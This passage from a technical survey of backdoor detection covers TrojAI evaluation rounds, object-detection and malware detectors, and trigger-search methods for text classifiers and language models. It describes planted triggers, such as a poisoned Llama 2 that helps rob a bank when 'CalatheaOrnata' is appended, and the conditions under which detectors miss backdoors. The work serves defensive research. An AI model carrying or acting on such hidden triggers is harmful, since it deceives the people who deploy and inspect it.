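Light training can leave a backdoor that works only some of the time. TrojAI's official tests excluded many such models. For example, in the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger in a backdoored model had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. The results on architecture and dataset therefore mostly concern strong backdoors. If one architecture is harder to backdoor, the rule would also exclude more of its models and leave those with the strongest backdoors.

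Reese and colleagues later tested detectors on some of the rejected models. For the question-answering round of August 2023, they used models whose triggered answers matched the attacker's intended ones poorly. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the official round required more than 0.75. They ran every detector the teams had submitted by March 2024. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors had learned to find something other than a highly reliable trigger.

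In the April 2024 round, by contrast, four detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 on the official models, but their results on 12 models with weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and Reese and colleagues don't separate trigger inversion from other methods in either test. Still, a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee good results on weaker ones.

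The attack success rate also reveals little about how a network learned its backdoor. The triggers that ABS missed worked more than 99 per cent of the time, as did most of those in the heavily trained language models. Yang and colleagues chose poisoning rates that gave similar success rates on different datasets, but similar success rates don't make backdoors equally easy to detect. Nor can the near-perfect success rates in the depth experiment by Qiu and colleagues rule out training as a cause of Neural Cleanse's failures. Nobody has shown that training was the cause, which would require training the same deep networks in several ways.

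### An experiment to separate the causes

A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the factors, would avoid the confounding. Two architectures, two datasets and two training lengths make eight combinations. For each one, the experimenters could train 30 clean networks, 30 backdoored ones with a low poisoning rate and 30 with a high rate, or 720 networks in total. The trigger, learning rate and batch size would stay the same, and each network would start from different random weights.

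Let r(D, L) be the detection rate for deep networks with long training, r(S, L) the rate for shallow networks with long training, and r(D, B) and r(S, B) the corresponding rates after brief training. The average effect of depth is

½ × {[r(D, L) − r(S, L)] + [r(D, B) − r(S, B)]}

This compares deep and shallow networks only at the same training length. In the worked table, both differences are zero, so the effect of depth is zero too. The same calculation for training length gives −30 points.

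The experimenters could also calculate the interaction, which is the difference between the two brackets:

[r(D, L) − r(S, L)] − [r(D, B) − r(S, B)]

If deep networks are harder for the detector to judge only after long training, the interaction between depth and training length will be negative. The detector would then be failing on the combination, which neither factor alone would adequately describe.

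The design has 240 backdoored networks of each architecture. At a detection rate of around 75 per cent, that would be enough to estimate the average effect of depth to within about 8 percentage points and the interaction to within about 16. The clean networks would show how the false-alarm rate depends on the same factors. Qiu and colleagues report that training a ResNet50 took about an hour on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, training 720 networks would take a month, although deeper networks or larger images would take longer.

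Two architectures trained for the same number of epochs may still not learn the backdoor equally well, so the experimenters should also record each network's loss on triggered inputs. If deep networks are harder to judge than shallow ones overall, but not at equal loss, depth probably matters because it changes how the network learns the backdoor. If deep networks are harder to judge even at equal loss, that would suggest that the architecture itself makes the trigger harder to find.

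## Object detection and malware classifiers

An object-detection network draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. According to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the documentation for TrojAI's February 2023 round, some backdoor triggers made objects change class, disappear or shift by the size of their box. Others made the network report an object where there was only the trigger. A backdoor detector built for image classifiers doesn't test for most of these effects.

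### How the search multiplies

SSD, a common object-detection network, starts with 8,732 candidate boxes for a 300×300-pixel image. It discards those with low confidence, and where several boxes for the same class overlap, it keeps the most confident one. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, about eight boxes remain per image.

For an image classifier with 20 classes, Neural Cleanse needs 20 searches. For an object-detection network with 20 classes, the inspector has to choose both a victim class and a target class, which gives 20 × 19 = 380 pairs. Treating the background as an extra class covers objects that vanish into it or appear out of it, and raises the number of pairs to 21 × 20 = 420. The inspector also has to choose which box the trigger should affect:

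420 × 8,732 = 3,667,440 combinations

At one second each, these searches would take 42 days, and the position of the trigger would still be an open choice.

*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that Neural Cleanse and two later methods of the same kind took about 50 hours per model on average on this task, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. Neural Cleanse took from two hours to a week, depending on the dataset and network. Reese and colleagues also list ABS among the 50-hour detectors, but Cheng and colleagues found that it took about eight minutes, which was fast enough, though it wasn't accurate.

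### ODSCAN, step by step

ODSCAN, developed mainly at Purdue, takes about seven minutes per model. It first selects which pairs of victim and target classes to search. For each class, it stamps random patches on or near objects of that class and records the network's average score for every other class. It keeps the five pairs with the highest scores. Poisoning trains the network to classify victim objects as the target class, and some of this tendency remains even without the exact trigger. In a test on 36 backdoored models, the top five pairs included the planted pair for 35 models, and the top two included it for only 28.

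ODSCAN then narrows down the boxes. It works with the candidates before the network filters them, because gradients can't pass through a keep-or-discard decision. A warm-up phase tries to turn all the candidates near the victim object into the target class. After that, the search minimises

Σ wᵢ · pᵢ · ℓᵢ

over all candidate boxes. Here ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy loss for turning box i into the target class, and pᵢ is the probability that the network currently gives that class. For a visible victim object, wᵢ is 1 for boxes that largely coincide with it and −1 for all others. A box with a probability of 0.5 has 500 times the weight of one with 0.001, so the search concentrates on the few boxes that have already begun to change. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, also criticise older methods for assuming that a trigger affects every example equally.

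The shape of the patch matters because some TrojAI models respond only to a trigger with the right shape, colour or texture. In one example, Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the position, size and target class of a grey triangle, and it still found a patch that rarely worked. ODSCAN restricts the search to polygons by cutting the corners off a small square. A line through the points (a, 0) and (0, b) cuts off one corner, and a pixel (x, y) lies in the part that remains if

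v = bx + ay − ab

is positive. To keep the shape adjustable by gradient descent, ODSCAN replaces this yes-or-no test with ½(tanh(γv) + 1). With γ at 10, this gives 0.98 when v is 0.2 and 0.02 when v is −0.2. Multiplying four such values, one for each corner, gives a mask that can form triangles, rectangles and other simple shapes.

The last step separates planted triggers from the natural triggers of clean networks, which are adversarial patches that can work on more than half of all images. ODSCAN reports a backdoor if its patch works on at least 60 per cent of images and the network's confidence in the target class is at least 0.8. On TrojAI's training models, the average success rate was about 42 per cent for clean models and 85 per cent for backdoored ones. The confidence limit has a smaller margin. In a comparison of five patches of each kind, average confidence was above 0.95 for planted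 triggers and about 0.8, the limit itself, for natural ones.

Cheng and colleagues removed each step in turn and tested the result on 12 backdoored and 12 clean models.

| Version | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ODSCAN | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 449 |
| Without selecting class pairs | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8,565 |
| Without narrowing the boxes | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 510 |
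| Without polygons | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 463 |
| Without the confidence test | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 444 |

Selecting pairs mostly saves time, while the restriction to polygons nearly doubles the number of backdoors detected. But this restriction assumes that the attacker used a polygon trigger. When Cheng and colleagues planted a pattern scattered over the whole image in one model, ODSCAN's patch worked only 10 per cent of the time with the restriction and every time without it. Widening the search area from 6 to 12 per cent of the image's width cut the number of backdoors detected from 11 of 12 to 5.

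### Accuracy by network and dataset

Cheng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 594 TrojAI models, in which ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 0.94 and the detectors adapted from image classification reached 0.61. The percentages in their main comparison correspond to only 265 models, but the accuracy gap is far too large to be chance. The table gives the results and the model counts worked out from those percentages. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, whereas SSD does both at once. DETR is a transformer, and ABS can't process it.

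| Images | Network | Models | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes with invented signs | SSD | 32 | 59% | 72% | 84% |
| Street scenes with invented signs | Faster R-CNN | 28 | 61% | 61% | 89% |
| Street scenes with invented signs | DETR | 31 | 61% | – | 100% |
| COCO photographs | SSD | 72 | 54% | 56% | 94% |
| COCO photographs | Faster R-CNN | 72 | 57% | 61% | 100% |
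| Aerial photographs | SSD | 15 | 67% | 60% | 93% |
| Aerial photographs | Faster R-CNN | 15 | 60% | 60% | 93% |

These figures somewhat overstate every detector's performance. Cheng and colleagues chose ODSCAN's limits using TrojAI's training models, apparently the same ones used in this comparison, and gave each rival the threshold that produced its best results.

ODSCAN misjudged 10 of the 119 SSD models, 4 of the 115 Faster R-CNN models and none of the DETR models. The difference between SSD and Faster R-CNN could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was lower on street scenes than on COCO, but the COCO models had only two kinds of backdoor, so the dataset may not be the reason. Switching from an adapted image detector to ODSCAN had a much larger effect than any effect of the network or dataset.

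### Two object-detection rounds

TrojAI's hidden test sets provide a stricter comparison. NIST trained all the models for the August 2022 round on COCO (its own records date the round to July). The February 2023 round was more varied.

| | August 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | 2 | 3 |
| Images | COCO photographs | street scenes and aerial photographs |
| Effects of the trigger | 2 | 4 |
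| ROC-AUC of ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| ROC-AUC of the best other entry | 0.963 | 0.763 |

In February 2023, ODSCAN was the only entry to meet the round's goal of a cross-entropy below 0.34. The best weight-analysis detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.694.

The last row of the table compares different detectors. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the August winner combined trigger inversion with a classifier trained on reference models, and that this approach failed in February. But Reese and colleagues write that the August winner was a customised version of ODSCAN from the same group. The fall from 0.963 to 0.763 is therefore poor evidence that any one detector got worse. The collapse of the linear weight classifier between the same two rounds is better evidence of that.

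The round also changed more than the architectures and datasets. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told participants that the new models had more spare capacity than the COCO ones. The triggers had more kinds of effect, and many worked only under certain conditions. NIST also left out DETR models for the aerial photographs because their training was unstable, so the round can't show how a transformer and aerial images would together affect detection. ODSCAN performed well despite all these changes, but any of them could have lowered the other teams' scores.

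### A retest with other triggers

ODSCAN did far worse in tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. They planted backdoors that affect the whole scene. One kind of trigger makes all objects vanish, another fills the picture with false detections, and a third gives every object the same label. They used two architectures and two datasets, COCO and the 20-class PASCAL VOC, which made 12 settings with 18 backdoored and 18 clean models each. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50 per cent in all 12 settings. In 18 further settings, with other attacks and networks, its average ROC-AUC was 0.58.

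ODSCAN was not built to detect some of these backdoors. It searches for a victim class and a target class, and a trigger that fills the scene with arbitrary false detections has neither. But Cheng and colleagues had tested ODSCAN against the attack that relabels every object, and its accuracy was 95 to 100 per cent on three architectures.

ODSCAN had correctly classified all 72 TrojAI models that combined COCO with Faster R-CNN, so neither the dataset nor the architecture can explain the failure by itself. It had also reached 95 per cent on 20 SSD models trained on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. The triggers are a more likely cause. Wang, Zhao and colleagues write that ODSCAN searches for a patch of one colour and can't recover a pattern such as a chessboard, and that searching longer didn't help. However, Cheng and colleagues had used ODSCAN to recover a trigger shaped like a traffic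 sign, after giving it the target class.

A detector that raises no alarms, true or false, may also have been poorly configured for the new models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used the settings from the ODSCAN paper and were promoting a rival method, so their result may understate how well ODSCAN can perform when carefully tuned. The result is still a fair warning to an inspector who plans to use the published settings.

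Their own detector, DistScan, compares how often each class appears among a network's candidate boxes with how often it appeared in the training data, rather than inverting triggers. It also has to suit the architecture. On PASCAL VOC, DistScan was 100 per cent accurate for YOLOv5, a single-stage network like SSD, with ordinary pictures. For Faster R-CNN, it was 68 per cent accurate with ordinary pictures and 96 per cent accurate with pictures cropped to single objects.

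### Malware and network traffic

The inputs of a malware classifier are less flexible than images, where most pixels can take any colour without making the picture invalid. The networks in TrojAI's PDF round, for example, classified files using 135 properties, such as the number of pages and JavaScript objects. Gradient descent might produce a file with 2.5 pages, or a combination of properties that no working file could have. The size of a change is also hard to define, because adding ten pages can't be compared with adding ten scripts in the way that two changed pixels can be compared.

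The table lists four of these rounds. A packer is a program that compresses or disguises another program, often to hide malware.

| Round | Input | Network's task | ROC-AUC | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files, December 2022 | 135 file properties | malware or harmless | up to 0.99 | attribution |
| Android apps, November 2023 | app properties | malware or harmless | 0.99 | listed as trigger inversion |
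| Network traffic, February 2024 | packets as 28×28 images | malware or harmless | 0.71 | listed as trigger inversion |
| Windows programs, August 2024 | program files | identify the packer | none listed | – |

The first three are two-class tasks, so Neural Cleanse's anomaly index would be useless even if the search respected the limits on each feature.

The PDF result came from attribution, which measures how much each input feature contributes to a network's output. In its simplest form, attribution multiplies the feature's value by the gradient of the loss with respect to that feature. A second classifier, trained on reference models, then checks these contributions for unusual patterns. NIST released 120 training models for the round, half of them backdoored. Because the method doesn't construct a trigger, it can't produce an impossible file.

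The way TrojAI built these backdoors may have made them easier to detect with attribution. Reese and colleagues explain that the evaluators used Shapley values to find the features that mattered most to a clean network. They then set between 3 and 30 of these features to very common or very rare values in some of the harmless training files, without changing the labels. Attribution also measures feature importance, so it was well suited to finding such a trigger. It might work less well if an attacker used features that a clean network mostly ignores.

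The Android and network results both come from the SRI-led team. Reese and colleagues list them in their chapter on trigger inversion, but they title the chapter's section on SRI's methods "Anomaly over Attention and Attribution Patterns", so it is unclear how much these detectors relied on searching for triggers and how much on attribution.

The traffic classifiers were small convolutional networks whose inputs were laid out as images, with one pixel per byte, so methods from image classification should have been easiest to apply there. The Android classifiers, which NIST describes as small feed-forward networks, used lists of app properties. Given these formats, the difference between 0.99 and 0.71 is unexpected. But each figure is a single team's result in one round, and the rounds also differed in their triggers and training data.

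NIST describes the Windows models as packer classifiers, so that round did not cover models that tell malware from harmless programs. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists six security rounds, including a second one on network traffic. Trigger-inversion scores for only two of the six are limited evidence of how well the method works on security tasks.

### What it takes to change tasks

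Reese and colleagues conclude that a detector that works well for one kind of AI often fails for another. The general technique may stay much the same, but they write that "altering domains required significant work from the teams". ODSCAN shows how much work this can take. Its developers still searched for a small patch, but they needed a new way to choose classes, a new loss for the bounding boxes, a restriction on the patch's shape and a new rule for deciding whether a model has a backdoor.

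For a new kind of task, the inspector would have to adapt the search and then test it on reference models. TrojAI's findings on architecture and dataset come from detectors that had already gone through this work. Those findings, like ODSCAN's result on KITTI, support using ODSCAN on another object-detection network with similar triggers. They don't extend to using a detector built for image classifiers on object-detection networks, where Neural Cleanse was right only 58 per cent of the time even with its best threshold.

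## Text classifiers and language models

To find a trigger in an image, a detector changes each pixel slightly and keeps the changes that make the target class more likely. This doesn't work for text, because words are discrete and a detector can't change "seriously" slightly as it can a shade of grey. Following the gradient can therefore produce a better trigger that doesn't correspond to any real words.

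### Searching among words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient descent can adjust these numbers smoothly, but nearly every point it reaches lies between real tokens, and the nearest real token may have no effect on the model. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers.

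PICCOLO and DBS, both from the Purdue group, search over mixtures of words instead. As Reese and colleagues explain, PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and represents it with a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Splitting words into tokens would normally block the gradient, so PICCOLO replaces that step with matrix multiplications that give the same result for real words. The optimiser then shifts probability towards words that make the model give the wrong answer.

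PICCOLO looks for likely trigger words rather than the whole trigger, whose length the inspector doesn't know. These words may rarely flip the output by themselves, so PICCOLO also tests how clearly the model's internal representation of a sentence encodes each word's presence, and whether the final classifier relies on that information. If the trigger is "tell me seriously", a strong response to "seriously" may be enough to reveal the backdoor. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI text rounds and two other kinds of attack, PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was about 0.9.

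DBS aims for the actual tokens. It feeds the model a weighted average of all the token embeddings, in which token i has the weight

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The search adjusts the scores z, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.2, the highest-scoring token has more than 99 per cent of the weight, so the mixture is almost a real token.

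A low temperature from the start would make the search settle on a valid token that has little effect. DBS therefore changes the temperature during the run and gradually narrows the search to a single token. This assumes that the true trigger remains the best solution at every temperature. On models from three TrojAI rounds and three other attacks, DBS, which uses gradients, was up to 28 per cent more accurate than a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate triggers by trial and error. Gradients are evidently still useful for text, even though they don't lead directly to words.

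### Three text tasks

TrojAI's text models classified sentiment, labelled named entities or answered questions from a passage, and the output that a backdoor forces differs between these tasks. In one backdoored question-answering model, the word "playfully" anywhere in the passage made the model answer "playfully", so a detector can't just try each class in a fixed list.

The table gives the ROC-AUC of each team's trigger-inversion detector, as listed by Reese and colleagues.

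| Round | Task | Purdue | Indiana University | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | sentiment | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| April 2021 | sentiment | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| May 2021 | named entities | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| September 2021 | question answering | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| January 2022 | all three | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Purdue's scores hardly changed with the task and were slightly above its scores in the image rounds. Indiana's score fell by 0.16 between two rounds that used the same task. Once a team had adapted its search to text, the choice of detector seems to have mattered more than whether the model judged sentiment or answered questions.

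Reese and colleagues left the March 2021 round out of their analysis of architecture and dataset because the teams solved it immediately and some of its supposedly clean models were poisoned. Some of the 36 models in that round that were labeled clean but widely flagged may therefore have been poisoned.

Detection depended heavily on the form of the trigger. In September 2021, the eleven detectors analysed, eight of them from the Purdue team, caught 91 per cent of backdoors with single-word triggers and 77 per cent of those with phrases. In January 2022, detectors caught only 32 per cent of backdoors with one kind of phrase aimed at named-entity models, but were right 86 per cent of the time on all other models. That phrase type appeared in only about 17 models, so it barely affected the overall scores.

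### The August 2023 exception

Architecture had little effect in most text rounds, but the question-answering round of August 2023 was a clear exception. Detectors were right 94 per cent of the time on MobileBERT and 74 per cent on TinyRoBERTa. The published figures imply 82 per cent for the third architecture, RoBERTa-base. Ten detectors each judged 80 models of each architecture. Even if all ten had made the same mistakes, the margin of error for the 20-point gap would be about 11 points.

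Size alone can't explain the gap, because MobileBERT and TinyRoBERTa are both compact versions of larger models. The architectures may have differed in how closely they fitted their training data, which could account for part of the gap, since the detectors were right 91 per cent of the time on models with a higher training loss and 78 per cent on the rest. Only one of the ten detectors came from the Purdue team, and the round doesn't appear in the list of trigger-inversion results, so the exception may mostly concern methods other than trigger inversion.

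Results from May 2021 are weaker evidence of a similar effect. Detectors were right 78 per cent of the time on named-entity models built on BERT, an early language model from Google, and 87 per cent of the time on the others. This gap could be due to chance if the detectors made similar mistakes.

### Words that already favour the target

Text classifiers have natural triggers that are easy to recognise. For example, adding "magnificent" to a negative review makes a sentiment model more likely to classify it as positive, and that response to the word isn't really an error. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a trigger search has to exclude such words. But a complete list of them rarely exists, and a list that is too long may include part of the real trigger.

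Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, replace the list with a penalty. They treat the language model as a classifier that answers with one token per class. For a candidate trigger z and target class t, they first calculate

M = average of [p(s | x, z) − p(t | x, z)]

over clean examples x whose correct class s is not t. M is 1 if the model stays certain of the correct class and −1 if the trigger makes it certain of the target.

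M alone is misleading. The researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a small Google language model, on film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." with "positive" as the target. The trigger worked every time, but "seriously" ranked only 830th among single tokens, and "effective" ranked first. For clean models, words such as "loves" and "awful" ranked highest.

The penalty uses the model's internal activations φ:

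C = average of cos[φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)]

Here x′ is a clean example of the target class. The first difference is the shift the trigger causes, and the second is the direction from an ordinary negative review to an ordinary positive one. Their cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A word like "magnificent" shifts the review in the ordinary positive direction, whereas a planted trigger changes the answer by shifting the review in a different direction.

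The search minimises M + λC. With λ at 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and falls to 2,354th place, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second. The published ranks don't follow exactly from the published scores, but the discrepancies are far too small to explain these changes. The penalty dominates the ranking because M lies between −1 and 1. CSO-LLM then bases its verdict on M alone, comparing classes if there are at least five and applying a fixed threshold if there are fewer.

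One version of CSO-LLM searches over real tokens. It keeps the 20 best candidates, extends each by one token in every possible position, and stops when the score improves by less than 5 per cent. The other version uses gradient descent to build embeddings that need not match any real token, so it can detect a backdoor but not identify the trigger.

Li and colleagues choose λ and the internal layer without reference models. They make copies of the suspect model, plant a known backdoor in ten of them and fine-tune ten others on clean data. They then keep the settings that best detect the known backdoor.

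### Results across models and datasets

The main experiments covered two sizes of Flan-T5 and two of Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models either classified the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2 or sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers into seven topics. The trigger was "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb". For each trigger, the attacker either changed the labels of the poisoned examples or left them correct.

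The table combines these four attacks at the higher poisoning rate. Each cell gives the number of backdoors detected out of 40, then the number of false alarms on ten clean models. A detection counts only if the detector also identifies the correct target class. The CSO-LLM figures are for the version that searches real tokens.

| Model | Dataset | CSO-LLM | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | SST-2 | 39 / 1 | 37 / 0 | 12 / 10 |
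| Qwen3-4B | SST-2 | 37 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 19 / 4 |
| Flan-T5-small | SST-2 | 39 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 12 / 7 |
| Flan-T5-large | SST-2 | 37 / 2 | 27 / 6 | 31 / 8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yahoo | 40 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 5 / 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yahoo | 38 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 15 / 9 |
| Flan-T5-small | Yahoo | 38 / 0 | 19 / 2 | 15 / 6 |
| Flan-T5-large | Yahoo | 37 / 1 | 8 / 0 | 9 / 1 |

CSO-LLM detected between 37 and 40 backdoors in every setting. PICCOLO's results depended heavily on the dataset. It detected 75 per cent of the backdoors on SST-2 but only 22 per cent on Yahoo, where it rarely flagged any model, backdoored or clean. Its false alarms also varied with the model. It raised none on Flan-T5-small with SST-2 but flagged six of the ten clean Flan-T5-large models. DBS flagged most of the clean models in six of the eight settings.

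The dataset alone is a poor predictor of how well PICCOLO will do. Yan and colleagues found that it missed almost all the backdoors in their ordinarily trained SST-2 models, which used a different network and different triggers. Li and colleagues also had to rebuild the rival detectors for these models and shortened PICCOLO's assumed trigger from seven words to three, so the table may understate how well PICCOLO can perform.

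CSO-LLM detected only slightly fewer backdoors when the poisoning rate was lower. In the four settings tested at both rates, it detected 143 of 160 backdoors at the lower rate and 155 of 160 at the higher one.

CSO-LLM also recovered most of the longer trigger, "Tell me seriously", finding 451 of 480 trigger tokens across the eight settings at the higher poisoning rate. For Qwen3-4B, the published recovery figures for CSO-LLM and two variants are identical across the two datasets, so one table may repeat the other's numbers by mistake.

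A detector can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger. On Flan-T5-small with SST-2, PICCOLO found only seven of the 60 tokens in the longer trigger but detected 31 of the 40 backdoors. It also detected 69 of the 80 SST-2 models with the trigger "mb", which wasn't in its word list.

The main drawback of searching real tokens is the time it takes. With 20 candidates, a search for triggers of up to three tokens takes 1 + 20 × (2 + 3) = 101 times as long as a scan of single tokens. For Qwen3-0.6B on SST-2, the search took about 23 hours per model on an A100 GPU, compared with one hour for PICCOLO and eight minutes for DBS. The embedding version of CSO-LLM took 20 minutes but was less accurate. Over all eight settings, it detected 281 of 320 backdoors and raised ten false alarms on 80 clean models, compared with 305 detections and five false alarms for the token version.

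The penalty can also hide a planted trigger made of words that naturally suit the target class. Both versions missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", though they detected most of those with "magnificent" alone. However, the longer trigger was not very specific, since other positive words such as "excellent" typically flipped 42 per cent of reviews in the same models.

### Searching for the forced output

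A model that generates free text has no list of classes for an inspector to check one by one. The inspector knows neither the trigger nor the output it forces, and searching for both at once tends to fluctuate without converging, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026).

BAIT, another Purdue detector, searches only for the forced output. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "Michael! He is the best!" During poisoning, the model learns to produce this text after the trigger, but it also learns that each part of the text follows the part before it. If the inspector supplies "Michael" as the start of the answer, the backdoored model tends to complete the text even without the trigger.

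BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a continuation. It appends the token to each of a set of unrelated clean prompts and finds the next token with the highest average probability across them. It then adds that token and repeats the step. In a clean model, the continuation should vary with the prompt. If the same continuation stays highly probable after all the prompts, BAIT reports a backdoor. Because a small set of prompts can give a misleading average, BAIT follows several of the most likely tokens at each step and drops sequences that look too uncertain.

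This method needs one starting point per token instead of one for every combination of tokens. It also needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can examine models whose weights are secret.

Reese and colleagues describe a test on 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models and versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 8 billion parameters. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods, including an adapted DBS, that searched for the trigger and output together. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, cite the same two averages for 153 models with eight architectures. BAIT evidently works across several model families, at least when the backdoor forces a fixed sentence.

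### From perfect scores to near guessing

In TrojAI's April 2024 round, BAIT scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1, then did so again on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, without further tuning. SRI also had a perfect score. These results show that the detectors were good, but not that they were close to infallible, because the round had only 12 models, all based on Llama 2. If six of them had backdoors, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.95 and scores that followed normal distributions would separate them from the clean ones perfectly about four times in ten.

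By October 2024, every detector scored below 0.6 on a new set of language models. The type of backdoor may be one reason for the drop. In April, each trigger made the model output a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words, which is what BAIT searches for. A backdoor that makes a model rude or makes it write insecure code produces different words for every prompt, so there is no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

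Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, call these functional backdoors and try to get the model to identify its trigger. They ask the poisoned model to guess a trigger, attach the guess to harmful requests, and check how often the model then complies. They use reinforcement learning to reward guesses that are short and work. The model proposes real words, and the search doesn't need a gradient through the text.

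Before this training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters never guessed any part of their triggers. Teaching them to work backwards from answers to prompts barely helped. Even with 200 guesses, the average overlap between the best guess and the trigger was at most 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. With reinforcement learning, the ability to recover triggers appeared suddenly, within a few training steps. A filter based on the recovered triggers then spotted triggered prompts with 95.6 per cent accuracy.

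This method suits a company that fine-tunes models for untrusted customers better than it suits someone inspecting a downloaded model. It assumes the inspector knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The preparatory training also reuses the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, and an outside inspector rarely has that data.

Hasan and Hossain feed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times, to see whether the text drifts into a trigger. The method needs neither the training data nor the weights. They tested 20 ordinary starting prompts on each of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The method exposed backdoors in five of the six, while repeating the same prompt instead succeeded for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

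The sixth model was probably harder to expose than the others. If each starting prompt independently had the observed 19.2 per cent chance of leading to a trigger, all 20 prompts would fail on a model only 1.4 per cent of the time. The researchers had also planted backdoors from eleven categories, which gave the text many chances to include a trigger. A model with a single rare trigger would be a much harder test. The inspector must also be able to recognise malicious output, and the method raised two false alarms.

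### Natural triggers in language models

Reese and colleagues define natural trojans in language models as harmful behaviour that arises from patterns in ordinary training data, such as biases or accidental associations, but the experiments in their chapter cover only deliberately planted backdoors. The researchers examined attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it processes a new one.

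In one experiment, a poisoned Llama 2 model refused to help rob a bank, but agreed when the request ended with its trigger, "CalatheaOrnata". The trigger received a large share of the model's attention, partly because the experiment added up the attention to the trigger's seven tokens. A second experiment avoided that problem by comparing a clean Gemma 2 model with two poisoned ones, whose triggers were "thick" and "seriously". Each trigger received the most attention in the model that had learned it. But the comparison used only five prompts per trigger, and it doesn't show how often clean models have natural triggers or whether these cause false alarms.

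BAIT could also raise false alarms on clean models. A clean model that has memorised a proverb or a copyright notice might complete it after any prompt, just as a backdoored model completes its forced sentence.

Li and colleagues provide much more direct evidence for text classifiers. CSO-LLM wrongly flagged 76 of 80 clean models as backdoored when they ran it without the penalty on words that naturally favour the target class, but only five when they included the penalty.

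## Whether a detection threshold carries over to new models

Nearly every detector described so far reduces a network to a score and compares that score with a threshold. An inspector with one suspect network has to choose the threshold without knowing whether the network has a backdoor. ROC-AUC doesn't help with this choice because it measures only ranking. A detector that ranks networks perfectly can still misclassify the suspect network if the threshold is badly chosen.

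### Perfect ranking without a usable threshold

Suppose a detector gives these anomaly indices to 16 networks with two architectures.

| Architecture | Clean networks | Backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.9, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8 |
| B | 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9 | 3.6, 4.0, 4.5, 5.1 |

Within each architecture, every backdoored network scores above every clean one, so the ROC-AUC is 1 for both. A threshold between 1.4 and 1.9 classifies all the A networks correctly, and one between 2.9 and 3.6 does so for B. Because these ranges don't overlap, any single threshold used for both architectures makes at least four errors. The usual threshold of 2 makes five, missing one backdoored network in A and flagging all four clean networks in B.

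For all 16 networks together, the ROC-AUC is 0.84, because the backdoored network scores higher in 54 of the 64 possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. This suggests the problem but doesn't identify its cause. Calculating the ROC-AUC separately for each architecture would give two perfect results and hide the problem completely.

In the depth experiment by Qiu and colleagues, for example, Neural Cleanse gave the clean VGG19 and ResNet101 indices above 2 on GTSRB, while the backdoored Inceptionv4 and ResNeXt152 had indices below 2. A threshold of 2 or less flags both clean networks and a higher one misses both backdoors, so no threshold classifies more than two of the four correctly.

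Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, found that Neural Cleanse with a threshold of 2 flagged six of ten clean MobileNet networks trained on GTSRB, although its ROC-AUC for separating such networks from ordinary backdoored ones was 0.84. Qiu and colleagues found a similar weakness in MNTD, which doesn't invert triggers. It could have a good ROC-AUC and still be unable to judge an individual model.

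### Misleading probabilities

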